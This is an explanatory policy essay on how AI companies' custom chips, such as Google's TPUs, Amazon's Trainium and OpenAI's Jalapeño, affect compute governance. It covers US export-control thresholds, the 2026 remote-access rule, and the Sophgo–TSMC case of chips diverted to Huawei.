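# AI Developers' Own Chips and the Reach of Compute Governance

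## Who designs, makes, owns and uses an AI chip

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by controlling, tracking or measuring the computing hardware it needs. Developers use compute, or computing power, to train a model by adjusting its numerical weights on large amounts of data, and then to run the finished model for its users (inference). At a leading AI company, both jobs take tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Governments already practise compute governance. The United States, for example, requires licences to export fast AI chips to a number of countries. Researchers have proposed further tools, including a registry of chips and functions inside a chip that report on its use.

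Most of these rules and proposals were developed while Nvidia dominated the market and sold to many buyers. A merchant chip is one that a single firm designs and many firms buy. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now also have custom accelerators, which are AI chips that a company designs, or pays another firm to design, at first for its own data centres. One company can be the designer, owner and user of such a chip, but the tools of compute governance mostly rest on the assumption that these are different companies.

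### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early case for governing AI through its hardware. It named four properties that make compute suitable for this. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work fills big data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a physical chip from a buyer, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access to the chips can count them and measure their speed, memory and connections. Finally, few firms can make the hardware. The paper also compared compute with the other ingredients of AI and found algorithms, for instance, hard both to detect and to withhold.

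They concluded from these properties that a government could do three things better: see who is developing what (visibility), influence who gets to build which systems (allocation), and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement).

The last property, the small number of suppliers, matters most here, and the paper treated it as strengthening the other three. It reported that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that TSMC depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI work). It added that these facts could change. The first two concern manufacturing and apply to custom chips as well. Google's chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), is not a GPU, so the Nvidia figure leaves out whatever Google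 was making for itself at the time.

### The path of an Nvidia GPU

Sastry and colleagues outlined the supply chain as design, fabrication and testing, followed by distribution, accumulation in data centres, and use. They discussed an international chip registry that governments might build. The records that exist now are ordinary commercial ones, and one can roughly infer who holds them from who trades with whom.

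Nvidia designs the GPU and keeps the design files. It orders the chips from TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC records who placed the order and how many silicon wafers it processed. A packaging plant then joins each finished piece of silicon to stacks of fast memory in a single housing. The plant's count of working units is a better measure than the wafer count, because some of the silicon on every wafer fails. Nvidia sells the GPU to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and from this sale on, both buyer and seller record each transaction. The server maker sells the complete machine to a data-centre operator or to a reseller, whose invoice names the company it believes is the end customer. The operator has an asset list, a site and a power bill. If it rents the machine out, it also has an account, payment records and usage logs for the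 company that runs a model on it.

No company in this chain knows a chip's full history. TSMC may not know where the chip ended up, Nvidia may not know what anyone ran on it, and the cloud company that rents it out has no particular reason to know how many others exist. An investigator can still reconstruct the history by combining the companies' records, because two firms with different interests record each handover. A false entry in one firm's records won't match the other's unless the two collude or one has deceived the other. A chip can also be diverted from its declared path at any handover, which is why smuggling mostly happens through intermediaries.

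### The path of a Google TPU

Google began developing TPUs more than a decade ago to meet its own growing need for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026. Google worked with Broadcom, which helped with the design and coordinated production. In this role, Broadcom is a design-services firm, turning a customer's chip architecture into a product that a factory can make. TSMC manufactures the chips, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

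Producing a TPU involves more companies than producing an Nvidia GPU. Broadcom acts as an intermediary between Google and the foundry, TSMC. Since Broadcom arranges the manufacturing, it presumably holds order records that Nvidia would hold for its own chips. Google is now dividing this work among more firms. It has signed a deal with Broadcom's rival Marvell that includes some TPU work, and the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek is reportedly involved too, though Google's chip chief, Amin Vahdat, declined to discuss either firm's role. An outsider trying to count the TPUs in existence might soon have to combine records from several design-services firms or get the figures from TSMC.

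The two paths separate after packaging. If the TPU goes into a Google data centre to train Gemini, Google's own family of models, transfers inside Google replace four arm's-length transactions. Google does not sell the chip to a server maker, because any outside firm that assembles the racks works on chips Google already owns. There is no reseller. Google is also the data-centre operator and the user, so there is no sale to an operator and no rental contract.

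Google must keep track of its own equipment, and its inventory may well be more complete than anything an investigator could piece together for a GPU that changed hands four times. But no second firm holds a matching record. The same is true of decisions about who gets the chips, which for a merchant chip leave traces in prices, contracts and delivery dates. On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, covered in Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, chief executive Sundar Pichai described the first priority as "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier". Allocation is one of the three governance capacities that Sastry and colleagues hoped to give policymakers, but for the TPUs Google keeps, it is an internal planning matter.

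### Kept, rented and placed chips

Some AI developers let other companies use or own the custom chips they design. Which of the lost transactions return depends on how far the chips spread beyond the developer, and there are three cases to distinguish.

A *kept* chip is in its designer's data centres, and the designer uses it for its own work. A *rented* chip is also in those data centres, but another company uses it through the designer's cloud service, so there is a contract, a bill and a customer who can say what it received. A *placed* chip is in a facility run by another company, which may have bought or leased the chip or may only host it.

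Whether a cloud company is using a chip itself or renting it out depends on whose job is running. The company could switch a chip between the two from one day to the next without touching the hardware, but putting it in someone else's building would require physically moving it.

The table shows the five main programmes as of early December 2026. The Maia and MTIA rows are based on general knowledge of Microsoft's and Meta's chips, and some details may differ for later generations.

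| Programme | Chip generation | Design partner | Foundry | Kept, rented or placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Eighth: 8t and 8i (April 2026); 8tx and 8i Max available in 2027 | Broadcom; some work for Marvell; MediaTek reported | TSMC | All three, with most chips kept or rented |
| Amazon Trainium | Trainium3; Trainium4 to follow | Led by Amazon's own unit, Annapurna Labs | TSMC | Kept and rented; direct sales planned from late 2027 |
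| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 (January 2026) | – | TSMC | Kept, in Microsoft's own cloud |
| Meta MTIA | Second version shown in 2024, newer chips since | Broadcom | TSMC | Kept |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | First (June 2026); second in development | Broadcom | TSMC | First systems due in late 2026, with data-centre partners |

The same foundry makes every chip in the table. Custom chips have not yet reduced the concentration in manufacturing that Sastry and colleagues described.

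OpenAI's row fits the cases least well. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, and said it would deploy it with data-centre partners over several generations. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that Broadcom handles the silicon implementation and the networking, and that Celestica, a contract manufacturer, builds the server racks. The chip is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre node, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips. If it does, another company will own a large share of OpenAI's "own" chips from the day they leave the factory, and both buyer and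 seller will have records of the sale.

OpenAI may also add suppliers. It disclosed a partnership with Samsung in September, and Ehsan's *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (2026) leaves open whether Samsung took any work from Broadcom. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and it still depends heavily on Nvidia because the chip is not for training.

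### How far Google and Amazon have moved

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the July call that Google had delivered TPUs to customers' data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. She named no customers, and the revenue was small. By September the head of Google's cloud business, Thomas Kurian, was describing three ways of making money from TPUs: renting them out in Google's cloud, selling them directly into customers' data centres, as with Anthropic, and selling them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports his remarks and a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that Google would sell TPUs with a power draw of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. These figures are an analyst's guess, but they imply that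 outside sales were still small in autumn 2026 and will run at more than five times that rate in 2027.

Google claims nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026). Most presumably rent the chips. The trading firm Jump Trading has thousands of TPUs. The cloud provider Oracle announced in October that its customers would be able to use TPUs from 2027. If those chips are in Oracle's data centres, the TPU will have a chain much like a GPU's, with an independent cloud company between the designer and the user and a payment at each step.

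Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the largest outside user on the public record and has the most complicated arrangements. It uses Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and in October 2025 it announced plans to add up to one million TPUs. In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*. Broadcom was already supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt in 2026. Anthropic expects to get the new capacity partly through Google's cloud and partly as Google-built TPUs that Broadcom supplies, most of it in the United States. It also has an option to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

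Broadcom's figure of one gigawatt in a single year seems inconsistent with Morgan Stanley's figure of 0.3 gigawatts of Google sales in half a year. Most likely, either the chips reaching Anthropic through Broadcom are partly Broadcom's sales rather than Google's, or the two figures cover different stages of delivery. Either way, a count of "TPUs sold by Google" may miss some of the TPUs that Google does not operate.

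Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards leasing the chips. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the loan, based on the papers Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Anthropic warned investors of potential conflicts of interest. The loan concentrates risk for investors, and it gives Broadcom a large stake in how Anthropic fares, which matters to anyone who hopes to check Anthropic's compute against a supplier's books. The two firms still keep separate books, but they are less independent of each other than Nvidia and a typical server maker are.

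Meta uses Google's TPUs, but it is unclear whether it owns any. In February 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta had signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to rent TPUs and was in talks to buy some for its own data centres as early as 2027. The Business Times ran the story as *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips*. Both companies declined to comment. By October Meta was running TPUs in production. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* places the chips in Meta's own buildings, but according to the article their location is unclear, and they may be rented chips in a Google facility.

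*Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 2 December that Meta was close to a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, the Blackstone venture, and to a separate deal with Google's cloud business. Neither deal was final. The lease would take three-quarters of the 500 megawatts that Crux hopes to rent out in 2027. Crux is a separate company with its own accounts, so by the definition above these would be placed chips as long as Crux runs the site, even though Google's parent, Alphabet, has a stake in Crux.

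Amazon is about a year and a half behind. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips*, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had turned down customers who asked to buy Trainium chips outright, and in June 2026 it was still only exploring a change. Inc. Russia explained that refusing made commercial sense because customers who rent the chips in Amazon's cloud also pay there for storage, networking, security and monitoring. Supply was also short. Trainium2 had almost sold out, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4 before its launch.

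By the end of November, Amazon had changed its policy. It will sell Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, a plan that chief executive Andy Jassy confirmed on the October earnings call, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The company is testing the chips in other companies' data centres and plans to sell complete systems rather than individual accelerators, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). Until those sales start, outside customers rent Trainium. They include Anthropic, which worked with Amazon through 2025 on Project Rainier, a cluster of a million chips.

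Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own work or for rental rather than selling them, and says that every TPU it has available is already under contract. Some AI developers both design chips and rent or buy them from others, or may come to do both. Meta designs MTIA and rents TPUs, OpenAI designs Jalapeño and, according to Bloomberg, plans to buy TPUs, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking at building its own chip.

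### Two expectations

People can draw opposite conclusions about oversight from all this. One is that oversight is easier when fewer parties handle a chip, so the main concern should be chips that are sold to others. A chip that its developer keeps never passes through a reseller, so there are fewer places for it to go missing. A regulator who wants to know where it is can ask one large, well-known company, which has a single inventory and a legal department that would not want to lie to the government.

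Oversight has always relied, usually implicitly, on checking a company's claims against the records of the companies it does business with. Regulators can compare a cloud company's claims about its chip purchases with Nvidia's sales figures, and a customer's claims about its training runs with the cloud company's bills. When one company designs, installs and uses the chip, these checks disappear once the chip leaves the foundry, and a regulator that asks only that company has no other source to check its answer against.

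The first expectation concerns chips reaching someone who should not have them, and the second concerns an owner who is entitled to its chips but misstates how many it has or what it does with them. A licensing rule or location check mainly addresses the first problem and a compute report mainly the second, so the same custom chip could make one tool stronger and another weaker.

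## How export rules apply to a chip its owner never sells

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, apply to a chip whether or not anyone has bought it. An exporter has to establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it. These questions apply both to a TPU that Google keeps and to a GPU that Nvidia sells, and the answers to the first three are mostly the same. The fourth became much more important on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule began to restrict what foreign data centres may do with chips after delivery. Since then, it has mattered that the same company designs, owns and operates the chip.

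### Speed and density

BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. A note to 3A090 lists tensor processing units alongside GPUs among the kinds of chip it covers, so Google's design was never exempt. Whether a chip is controlled depends on its speed and, for slower chips, on its speed per square millimetre.

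The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 gives 15,832, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the result hardly changes. Multiplying by the bit length therefore prevents a designer from getting a lower score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

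The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding silicon made with older manufacturing processes. The H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Without this measure, a company could split a fast chip into several smaller ones, each below the TPP limit.

The thresholds come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the November 2026 rule appears to leave them unchanged. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers chips somewhat below those thresholds: those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times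 the 4,800 threshold.

Google gave a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. If that is an 8-bit figure, as most readers assume, the TPP is 4,614 × 8, or 36,912, about 2.3 times that of an H100. Google's figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so it doesn't need to be doubled. The eighth generation is presumably faster.

The v5e, an older and slower TPU from 2023, is a better test of the rule. Google lists this low-cost chip at 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 3,144. That is below 4,800, so its classification depends on density. The largest piece of silicon that a factory can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres, and even at that size the v5e would have a density of 3.7, enough for 3A090.b. If it were smaller than about 531 square millimetres, its density would reach 5.92 and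 it would fall under 3A090.a. The v5e is therefore controlled whatever its exact size, although Google never offered it for sale.

3A090 covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 only if its maker also "designed or marketed" it for data centres, so ordinary gaming cards below that threshold are exempt. A company that builds an accelerator for its own data centres meets this condition even if it never markets the chip, because designing it for data centres is enough. A chip with a TPP above 4,800 is covered even if it was not designed or marketed for data centres, though a gaming card that meets that description can be eligible for easier licensing.

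The classification depends on what the designer discloses. National Law Review notes that TPP comes from the manufacturer's own performance claims. Many H100 buyers have tested those claims, but only a company's own employees can test its claims about a chip it never sells. This is a small weakness at present, because the large custom accelerators are so far above the thresholds that nobody could plausibly dispute their classification.

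### Shipping a chip to yourself

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of end user or end use inside a foreign country. None of these requires a sale. If Google moves a rack of TPUs from Oregon to its own data centre in Belgium, it has exported them.

Many TPUs may never enter the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and a supplier could send them straight to a site in Europe or Asia. US law still applies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. In practice, that means advanced chips from TSMC. BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

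BIS has also been willing to regulate transfers within a single company. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and let certain approved cloud companies build abroad under conditions. Those companies would have had to give BIS 60 days' notice before some transfers of chips between countries. Certain companies could have placed no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside a list of close allies, measured by adding up the TPP of the chips they owned. A TPU would have counted the same as a GPU. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so no cloud company ever had to comply with the cap.

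The remaining test is narrower and depends on the chip's destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sending covered chips to about 45 countries now requires a licence, whoever receives them, up from about 40 before November. Licence applications for China generally face a presumption of denial, while those for the United Arab Emirates face a presumption of approval. Exports to the Emirates need no licence if BIS has already approved the recipient and all the end users.

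The five additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. In these countries, the supplier needs no licence if it reports the shipment and the company that finally receives or uses the chips, or the parent at the top of its group, has its headquarters in the United States. Google can therefore keep installing TPUs in its cloud regions in Singapore, Jakarta and São Paulo without a licence. If a Malaysian cloud company wants to buy Nvidia GPUs or TPUs, its supplier must get a licence.

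The exemption requires a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. This may be the rule's most useful provision for chips that their owner keeps. When Google moves TPUs to its own site in Singapore, no customer records the move, but BIS will now get a count by product and date. However, the company may be reporting on itself, and the requirement covers only five countries, so a shipment to Finland or Japan needs no such report.

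### The customer's parent company

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it operates, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Restricted company" here means any company covered by this rule, including a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore or Ireland.

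For about a year, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved it from one section of the EAR to another, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement still applied, including to subsidiaries outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports.

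This guidance matters a lot for placed chips, since a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary needs a licence to take delivery of TPUs, just as it does for H100s. The guidance settled much less about rented chips, because the customer never receives the chip.

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences to sell some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. The chips must have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS gave the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include a 50 percent cap on volumes, checks that the customer is not passing on remote access, and third-party testing.

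Those limits don't exclude custom chips as such. Ironwood exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,912 and a memory bandwidth of about 7,400 gigabytes per second. Trillium, the previous TPU generation, has a TPP of 14,688 and far less bandwidth, so it would pass. But the policy covers only "commercially available" commodities. Google rented out Trillium in its cloud, and there seems to be no public ruling on whether renting makes a chip commercially available. A chip that its owner has never sold or rented out would presumably not qualify. Lawyers usually describe the volume cap as half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. If that is right, a company that has shipped none could export none. The policy therefore suits merchant chips. A company would have to start selling its accelerator in the United States before it could apply to sell it in China, and there is no sign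 that Google or Amazon wants to.

### Renting instead of buying

By 2025 a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared free to rent them in someone else's data centre. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly, and National Law Review links much of that growth to Chinese demand.

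BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect immediately, on 19 November, while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The rule also narrows the ways a foundry can show that a chip is not controlled, but its main new provision is a restriction on use.

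Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides for one, and BIS will review applications case by case.

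Twelve million is not a large number by the industry's standards. The Nvidia and AMD rows below are National Law Review's conversions. The two TPU rows are calculated the same way from Google's peak speeds, again assuming that Ironwood's is an 8-bit figure.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | 14,688 | 817 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
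| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Google Ironwood (seventh-generation TPU) | 36,912 | 326 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is equivalent to 95 servers of eight H100s each, which draw about one megawatt at full load. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. Google offers Ironwood in blocks of 256 or 9,216 chips. One small block comes to about 9.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but two small blocks exceed it, and one large block is 28 times the threshold.

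It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that companies covered by the rule receive, which suggests adding all their use together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes compute going to "a" restricted company and advises operators to track totals for each customer group, which suggests counting each group separately. The two readings give the same result for a small data centre with one Chinese tenant, but could give very different results for a global cloud with hundreds of Chinese-owned customers, each renting a few dozen chips. BIS should settle this before the rule becomes final.

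Operators can't get under the threshold by spreading a customer's compute over several buildings, because BIS also adds up compute across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. Large cloud companies aim to build something close to this. A regional data-centre firm with two separate halls may be able to show that they are not linked. Google or Amazon would find that harder, so each company's whole foreign network might count as one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

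BIS also considers whom the immediate customer serves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners can trigger the requirement if it is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. If the start-up's supply of models counts as compute "for" the Chinese company, then Google's supply of Gemini to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary might count too. The example does not settle this, because it concerns a tenant, whereas Google would be serving its own model directly from its own chips. If BIS did take the wider view, it would need a way to convert model sales into TPP, since a customer who pays for answers from Gemini has no particular number of chips.

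The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, as online shops and social networks do. The customer must use the compute for nothing else, a system that generates text, images or code does not qualify, and someone has to file the details with BIS. Katten points out that the exemption seems to conflict with the rule's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. The exemption depends on use, and the same chip can both run a recommender system and train a language model. Recommendation is one of the jobs Google designed TPUs to do, so the exemption could matter to it commercially, and Google would be best placed to notice if a customer switched to another use.

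### When the exporter is also the operator

Before Nvidia or a server maker ships merchant chips to a foreign data centre, BIS expects it to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag, and the law presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use unless it resolves the matter before shipping. A data centre that doesn't answer therefore doesn't get the chips. The seller has a strong reason to ask, because it would be the one breaking the law.

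If Google ships TPUs from the United States to its own data centre in Belgium and rents them out there, it is the exporter that must ask for information, the operator that must provide it, and the firm that screens the customers. Because Google would not withhold information from itself, the presumption of knowledge, the strongest part of the diligence rule, would not be triggered.

In exchange, Google can see its own customers and add up TPP for each one from its bills and usage logs. Nvidia has to rely on what operators tell it, so its instructions to them are fairly weak. In November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, which added that it was unclear how well this had worked.

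Better information also makes it harder to plead ignorance. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company whose own billing system shows 2,000 TPUs rented to a Chinese firm's subsidiary would struggle to deny having it. Once an investigator has the records, the case against an integrated company is easier to prove than the case against a chip seller two steps removed from the user. Getting an investigator to look is the harder part, because no supplier has asked a question that might expose the problem.

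How much the government has lost is best judged by comparing Google with Microsoft, which rents out Nvidia GPUs in its own foreign data centres. Microsoft sees its customers as directly as Google does and benefits from the same exemption for US companies in the five countries, so neither results from Google designing its own chip. In Microsoft's case, Nvidia also has a legal duty to ask, and it can stop shipping. I would give that power some weight, but not too much when the customer is one of Nvidia's largest.

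The difference also depends on who ships the chips. If Broadcom or a packaging company sends finished TPUs directly from Asia to Google's foreign site, that company is presumably the reexporter and would have to question Google, as Nvidia must question its customers. Placing TPUs with an independent operator abroad more reliably involves a second company, because whoever supplies them must question the operator about its tenants.

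BIS has filled part of the gap by making operators directly liable. The requirement applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and WilmerHale emphasises that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. If a data centre starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a transfer requiring authorization. Operators that were doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to Google as well as to Nvidia's customers, because the TPUs for Google's foreign sites are also subject to the EAR. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer.

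BIS can now also tell individual companies by letter that particular shipments need a licence. This power suits custom chips unusually well. A single letter to Google could cover the TPUs in its own data centres, while restricting the foreign use of a merchant chip this way might require letters to dozens of operators, some of them unknown to BIS.

### An older rule, newly read

BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 requirement covering chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. Most companies took this phrase to mean chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now maintains that it always included chips whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was such an entity, meaning one that used more than half of the data centre's total compute. Nvidia's 51% instruction looks like an attempt to stay within this limit.

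National Law Review treats the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable. If a company broke the requirement, BIS advises it to disclose the violation voluntarily. The older rule matters less to large cloud companies, because a Chinese tenant is unlikely to use more than half of a big Google site. It matters more to smaller operators that built a data centre around one Chinese customer, and those mostly run merchant chips. The 12 million threshold affects the large cloud companies more, because it applies regardless of how big the rest of the data centre is.

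Neither rule covers compute inside the United States. A chip in Iowa has not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the new restriction does not by its terms reach a Chinese company that rents it from abroad. This gap applies to GPUs and custom accelerators alike, but in practice it is large for custom accelerators. For example, most of the TPU capacity that Anthropic expects from Broadcom will be in the United States. A cloud company that wanted to keep a Chinese-owned customer could in principle move the customer's work from Singapore to Iowa.

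### The bills in Congress

BIS may not have the authority for everything it has done. It earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through the cloud, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to act first. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale pointed to the lack of a clear statutory basis for parts of the rule. If a court agreed, the duty on operators whose chips are already abroad would be most at risk, while the ordinary controls on shipping the chip would survive. The duty on operators matters for custom chips because it makes up for the lack of a seller.

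The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block licences for shipping advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, much as it can review arms sales. It would also exempt trusted US companies from licensing when they send chips to other countries, if they met conditions on security and ownership. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, and its progress since then is unclear. For a company that ships its own accelerators to its own data centres, the exemption would resemble the one BIS now gives in the five countries, but with stricter conditions, since BIS requires only a US headquarters and a monthly report.

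Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

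## Checks at the foundry and the question of who designed the chip

The export rules depend on someone knowing a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The customer for a custom chip sends the foundry a set of layout files and also tells it how fast the finished chip will be. The foundry can make the chip from the files without understanding what it does, and at that point nobody else has one to test.

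A company barred from buying an H100 can instead design a similar chip, or pay for a design, and order it from the foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. If the company understates the chip's speed or conceals who will receive it, the foundry may ship the chips without a licence.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

At least one customer seems to have done this on a large scale. The United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on its Entity List in 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US rules. In 2020 it extended the requirement to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped making them. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI accelerator, and found a die (a single piece of silicon) that TSMC had made.

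The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

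Two estimates of how many dies TSMC made differ, and neither comes from a published investigation. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on governing AI through compute and was then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design. Huawei's later 910C uses two such dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for a million 910Cs, before losses in packaging.

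In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, and the government doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew what was happening. No penalty or settlement appears to have become public since.

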